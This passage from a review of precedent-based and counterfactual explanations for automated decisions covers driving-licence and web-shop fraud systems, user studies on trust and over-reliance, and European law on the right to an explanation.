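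The precedents forced a single outcome for 2,926 test cases, and 2,742 of those outcomes (93.7 per cent) matched the expert's decision. The plain and combined methods use the same similarity measure for all other cases, so the difference in their accuracy must come from these 2,926. That difference implies that plain similarity got about 2,785 of them right (95.2 per cent). The a fortiori argument was slightly less reliable even where it gave a definite answer.

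Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame conflicting precedents. Of the 15,843 cases without free text, only 54.5 per cent were consistent. In some other cases, the office's experts found that a feature direction was wrong. One unusual precedent can force an outcome for people whose cases look nothing like it, whereas a similar case is less affected by a single odd decision elsewhere in the case base.

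High accuracy doesn't show that the program reasons as the experts do. Nouwens and colleagues say it would be evidence of this only if the program and the experts had the same knowledge and reasoned in the same way, and if different experts reached the same decisions. The conflicts in the case base suggest that different experts decided differently. Staff at the office particularly valued being able to see these inconsistencies and how their decisions changed over time. A similarity measure without directions can't show that a healthier applicant got a worse decision. In presenting the study, Nouwens and colleagues note that they neither compared the program with humans nor tested whether it was useful.

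### Checking suspicious web shops

The Dutch police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year, some about criminals and others about honest shops with delivery problems. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes a classifier in which precedents determine the output, though it can also abstain.

The program downloads a shop's pages, extracts features from them and applies rules to find factors for or against trusting the shop. For example, a trustmark logo counts against a shop if the company that issues the trustmark has no record of it. The program then recommends the outcome the precedents force, or reports "undecided" if they force neither.

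In one example, a shop seems trustworthy because it has an existing Chamber of Commerce number and a valid tax number. The program shows the past shop that supports this advice. It also shows that a foreign bank account would change the advice, and that the analyst can check for one by making a payment. The analyst can correct factors the program got wrong, such as a logo that isn't on the page, and add factors it missed.

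The analyst can decide an undecided shop and add it to the case base without creating a conflict. If the new case forced the opposite outcome for an existing precedent, that precedent would already have forced its own outcome for the new case, and the shop would not have been undecided.

The precedent faithfully explains the program's advice, because the program bases its advice on that precedent. It doesn't necessarily explain the final decision, which the analyst makes and may base on something else. Odekerken and Bex wanted analysts to check every result because a shop judged fraudulent goes offline and people tend to trust a classifier too much. They described the system while it was still under development and reported no accuracy figures.

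### Abstaining, using a default or finding a similar case

The driving data show how much the fallback matters. Of the 4,704 test cases without a single forced outcome, 2,570 applicants were fit and 2,134 were unfit. Always answering "unfit" in these cases would wrongly refuse all the fit applicants, while always answering "fit" would let all the unfit ones drive. Of these two defaults, "unfit" is better if letting an unfit person drive is more than about 1.2 times as bad as refusing a fit one.

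Following the most similar case produced 485 errors in 4,704 cases, far fewer than either default. More than half of the cases contained free text, and the method still agreed with the experts on 86.3 per cent of those. It agreed with them on about 94 per cent of the remaining 2,047.

Abstaining avoids these errors but leaves 62 per cent of the test cases to the experts. That could still save time if the experts trusted the other 38 per cent, where about one forced outcome in 16 was wrong. On COMPAS, AF-CBA could usually defend both outcomes, so a program that abstained in those cases would be nearly useless. New decisions can fill gaps between precedents, as they do for web shops, but they can't resolve conflicts like these.

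Each fallback calls for a different explanation. If the program uses a default, the honest explanation is that no precedent settled the case and that the office's policy is to refuse such cases. If it uses similarity, it can show the case that determined the answer, and Nouwens and colleagues suggest using the feature directions to explain the prediction. For instance, the program could list the relevant differences so that nobody mistakes a similar case for one that forces the outcome.

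Peters and colleagues propose another fallback, in which a more accurate black box decides the cases that AF-CBA can't, and AF-CBA then justifies the black box's answer. This would probably raise accuracy, but the precedent in those cases would again be a justification found after the prediction. The program should tell users whether the precedent they see was used to decide their case or only to justify the black box's decision.

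## What these explanations do for the people who receive them

A precedent can look equally convincing whether it decided a case or a program found it afterwards, and it can look convincing when the prediction is wrong. Only tests with people can show how much this matters, and such tests can measure four different things:

- Preference is how convincing, satisfying or useful people find an explanation.
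- Trust is how much confidence they have in the system. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.
- Understanding is how well they can predict the model's output for a new case.
- Decision quality is how often people decide correctly themselves when they have the model's prediction and its explanation.

An applicant refused a loan may be satisfied with the explanation and still not know whether the bank would lend her a smaller sum. Researchers who work on case-based explanation have seldom tested it with people, and when they have, they have mostly measured preference and trust. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake surveyed sixteen projects that explain the behaviour of case-based programs. Only five included a test with people, and one of those relied on two experts.

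### Convincing, useful and fair

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, ran what Gates and Leake believe was the first such test. In it, 37 people rated how convincing they found predictions of blood-alcohol levels that came with a past case, a rule or no explanation. The cases scored significantly better than the rules, which fits Nugent and Cunningham's argument that people believe a real event more readily than an abstract rule.

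The cases in this test were the ones on which the program had based its predictions. The result therefore supports showing similar examples, like case A in the loan example, but provides little evidence about a fortiori precedents like case B. Poché and colleagues also report that user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This finding concerns preference and doesn't show that people learn more from examples.

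The bronchiolitis system in Bakersfield was tested more realistically, with doctors who had to decide whether to admit or discharge young children. It showed them a precedent, a short text comparing it with the patient, and an estimate of the system's own confidence. According to Gates and Leake, 106 medical experts judged how confident they were in the system and whether the precedent was appropriate. Another 14 judged whether the nearest neighbour or the specially selected precedent explained the decision better. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that this type of explanation made the system more useful to practitioners. The doctors received all three parts together, so we can't tell how much the precedent contributed. A doctor's opinion that the system is useful also doesn't show that she discharged the right children.

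Opinions of an explanation also depend on who gives them. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, compared the ratings of the emergency doctors who had treated the patients with those of two specialists. The two groups agreed moderately well about the system's predictions, but much less about the value of the precedents and the text. A developer who asks one or two experts to choose between precedents, as in the early test of explanation utility, may therefore learn little about what users will think.

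People who receive a decision can react differently from people who assess a tool. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people how just they found automated decisions about matters such as loans and car insurance. The decisions were explained in four styles: the influence of each input, changes that would have led to a different outcome, statistics about people in the same demographic groups, and a similar past case. When 65 people each saw several styles, they judged decisions less just when the explanation was a past case. When 325 people each saw only one style, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanations.

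A real applicant usually sees only one explanation, so the second experiment is closer to her situation. The lower ratings in the first experiment may also reflect how the model makes decisions. Some participants objected to decisions that generalized from other people's behaviour, and an explanation that cites another customer makes that generalization obvious. A bank that switched to a different style of explanation to get better ratings would still make its decisions in the same way.

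### Liking an explanation without learning from it

The clearest evidence that the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that best help them understand a model concerns counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people use a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the limit for driving. Some participants received counterfactual explanations, such as "if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit". Others received causal explanations, such as "he was over the limit because he drank a lot", and a control group received descriptions that explained nothing. The participants then predicted the app's decisions.

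People made more accurate predictions with counterfactuals than with the control descriptions, but no more accurate than with causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted them more. A developer who measured only satisfaction would conclude that counterfactuals were the better explanation, although people had learned no more from them than from causal explanations.

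Participants also learned more easily from categorical features than from numerical ones. When Warren and colleagues turned numerical features into categories in a second study with 211 people (*Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*, 2023), participants predicted the app's decisions more accurately. This is a drawback for methods that copy exact values from past cases. An applicant who is told "if you had earned £40,000" has a definite target, but she may learn more about how the bank decides from "if you had been in a higher income band". An explanation can include both, as long as every income in the band would lead to the promised outcome.

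*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) repeats the comparison in four experiments with 731 people, using decisions about drink-driving and chemical safety. People again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the system's decisions no better with them. However, counterfactuals improved the accuracy of people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. An explanation can therefore help people with a task without giving them a better model of the system, and testing only their understanding would not have shown this benefit.

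Examples did less well in *Evaluating XAI*, a 2021 study in which Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested advice for people with diabetes. Rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the system's advice. Neither rules nor examples helped them predict what the system would advise next or improved their performance on the task. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that both kinds of explanation cover a single decision and leave out the reasoning behind it. The same is true of an a fortiori precedent, since the user has to work out which other cases it settles.

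People may also fail to notice which counterfactuals teach them more. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested this with a game in which players had to learn how to feed imaginary animals. One group received counterfactuals with the smallest possible changes, and the other received ones that a program had also kept close to realistic data. The first group learned more, but the two groups described their experience in much the same way. This is some evidence against showing an unaltered neighbour, which is very plausible but differs from the person's own case in many ways. The game was abstract, though, and players with no experience of the animals couldn't recognize an absurd suggestion as easily as a loan applicant who is told she should be 140 years old.

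Newer studies have mostly examined which explanations people like. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), Domnich and colleagues analysed ratings from 206 people. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested changes seemed feasible and whether people believed they would work. It had little to do with how complex an explanation seemed, which gives some support to those who doubt that the number of changes should be strictly limited. But believing that a change will work is no evidence that it will, as in the case of the applicant who loses points for changing jobs. Aryal and Keane's 2026 tests of semi-factuals likewise measured which explanations people found more useful.

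### When the prediction is wrong

An explanation that makes correct predictions more convincing may do the same for incorrect ones. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested this in *Play MNIST for Me!*, using a neural network that reads handwritten digits and a case-based twin that supplies examples. In two experiments with 349 people, participants who saw the examples judged the network's mistakes to be more correct than other participants did. People trusted the network less once its error rate rose above 4 per cent, so they noticed mistakes in general, even though the examples made individual mistakes look more reasonable.

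That can help an engineer who wants to understand an error, but it is dangerous for someone whose job is to catch errors. In the diabetes study, both rules and examples persuaded people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong.

Other experiments had better results. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, compared examples with explanations that show how much each feature contributed. People made better decisions when they saw examples, and the feature-based explanations made them rely too much on the AI. The researchers trace the difference to how people used their intuition to decide when to override a prediction. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI for Human-AI Collaborative Clinical Decision Making*, asked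 seven therapists and ten laypeople to assess the movements of stroke patients. Both groups relied too much on the AI's wrong outputs, but adding counterfactuals reduced this by 21 per cent compared with highlighting important features alone. With only 17 participants, that figure is a rough guide.

These results differ partly because some explanations made faults easier to find than others. A set of similar cases can reveal that past outcomes were mixed, and a counterfactual can show that a tiny, irrelevant change would reverse the answer. An explainer that searches only for supporting evidence leaves out these clues. On the full Churn data, such an explainer could have given a perfect a fortiori argument for almost all of the classifier's errors.

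Nugent and colleagues built a system that adds a past case with the other outcome when its confidence falls below a threshold. It also describes how the feature values in both cases affect the classification. In a test with only 12 people, such warnings seemed to reduce confidence in the predictions. The warnings would still have been useful if people became more doubtful about the predictions that were wrong.

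An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and persuasive precedents raise the share of its predictions that people follow from 80 to 95 per cent, with right and wrong predictions followed at the same rate both before and after.

| | Right predictions followed (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
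| No precedents | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Persuasive precedents | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The precedents raise the accuracy of people's decisions by nine percentage points, but only because people follow the model's predictions more often. People catch fewer of the model's errors than they do without the precedents, and they would be more accurate still if they accepted every prediction. Studies therefore need to report separately how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. The second rate matters most when human review is meant to be a safeguard.

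There are no figures on how most of the methods that produce a fortiori arguments affect users. The papers that introduced AF-CBA, AA-CBR, NICE, and Keane and Smyth's method for building counterfactuals tested them on worked examples or data sets, not on users. Hierarchical precedents and the method that derives changes from relevant differences rest on proofs rather than user tests. Nouwens and colleagues didn't test whether their driving-licence program was useful either. For twin systems, Gates and Leake cite an extensive survey by Keane and Kenny that found fewer than five adequate user tests of whether cases make a model easier to interpret.

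A builder could fill part of this gap with a fairly simple experiment. Participants would decide the same cases with no explanation, with the nearest neighbour, with a precedent that forces the outcome, or with that precedent alongside one for the opposite outcome. If forcing precedents are better than nearest neighbours, people should follow more of the right predictions without following more of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they could predict the model's output for new cases without help, to test whether they had learned anything lasting.

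### What European law requires

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no binding right to an explanation.

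The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The explanation the company later gave her didn't match the decision. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

The Court ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, so her understanding matters more legally than her satisfaction.

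The Court also said that, for profiling of the kind in this case, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. This helps anyone who builds counterfactual explanations, but the Court offered it only as one possibility and left the assessment to the Austrian court.

A single counterfactual may also not satisfy the wording. "If you had earned £40,000 and owed £4,000, the bank would have approved the loan" shows that income and debt matter together, but not whether the bank used the applicant's address or age, or how much difference either made. A safer explanation would list the personal data the model used and describe the effect of varying each item, including any that the program holds fixed when searching for practical advice.

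A fortiori arguments are harder to fit to the ruling, which does not discuss them. A precedent found after the prediction doesn't describe the procedure the model actually applied. A precedent fits the ruling better when it determines the output, as in the police's web-shop system. In other cases, a bank could add a precedent to support its decision, but it would be unwise to offer only that.

Precedents could still help someone check an explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought Dun & Bradstreet should provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's own. With enough detail about each person, the list would work as a case base, and she could look for people with weaker records and better scores. But it would also expose other people's data. The Court held that a company which believes an explanation would reveal protected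 personal data or trade secrets must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

Builders therefore can't use privacy as a reason to withhold every explanation. An auditor or judge may also ask to see the complete precedents, so the program should keep them even if the applicant sees only rounded limits.

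The AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that used the system. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

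Neither a precedent nor a counterfactual conveys the system's role in the decision. If a loan officer overrode the model, or approved its output without looking at the file, the applicant needs to be told separately. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would bring Article 86 close to the standard the Court set for the GDPR.

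Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. It moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it keeps the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms.

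Few people may be able to use the Article 86 right yet. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III rules start to apply, unless the systems' designs change significantly after that. Public authorities that use such systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under a literal reading, a private bank that introduced its credit model in 2026 doesn't have to explain its decisions under Article 86 unless it significantly changes the model's design after the rules start to apply in 2027. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because otherwise Article 86 would bind almost nobody for its first sixteen months. The exemption doesn't affect the GDPR, so a bank that refuses people automatically already has to explain its decisions.
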